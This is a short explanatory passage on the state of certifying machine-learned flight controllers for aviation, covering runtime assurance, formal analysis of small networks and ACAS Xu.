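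As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of an authority certifying a learned flight controller on the basis of a runtime layer, though there may be military approvals that are not public. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes AI in commercial aviation as limited to supporting operations, with safety-critical roles still to come.

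The first learned component approved for a critical function may not rely on runtime assurance either. Cofer lists runtime assurance as one of eight tools and suggests starting with networks that are non-critical or simple. For a network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, formal analysis or very dense testing might rule out unintended behaviour directly, and he considers approval up to level A possible. ACAS Xu is close to this type, but for a network that steers from camera images, the safety argument would have to depend mostly on the runtime layer.
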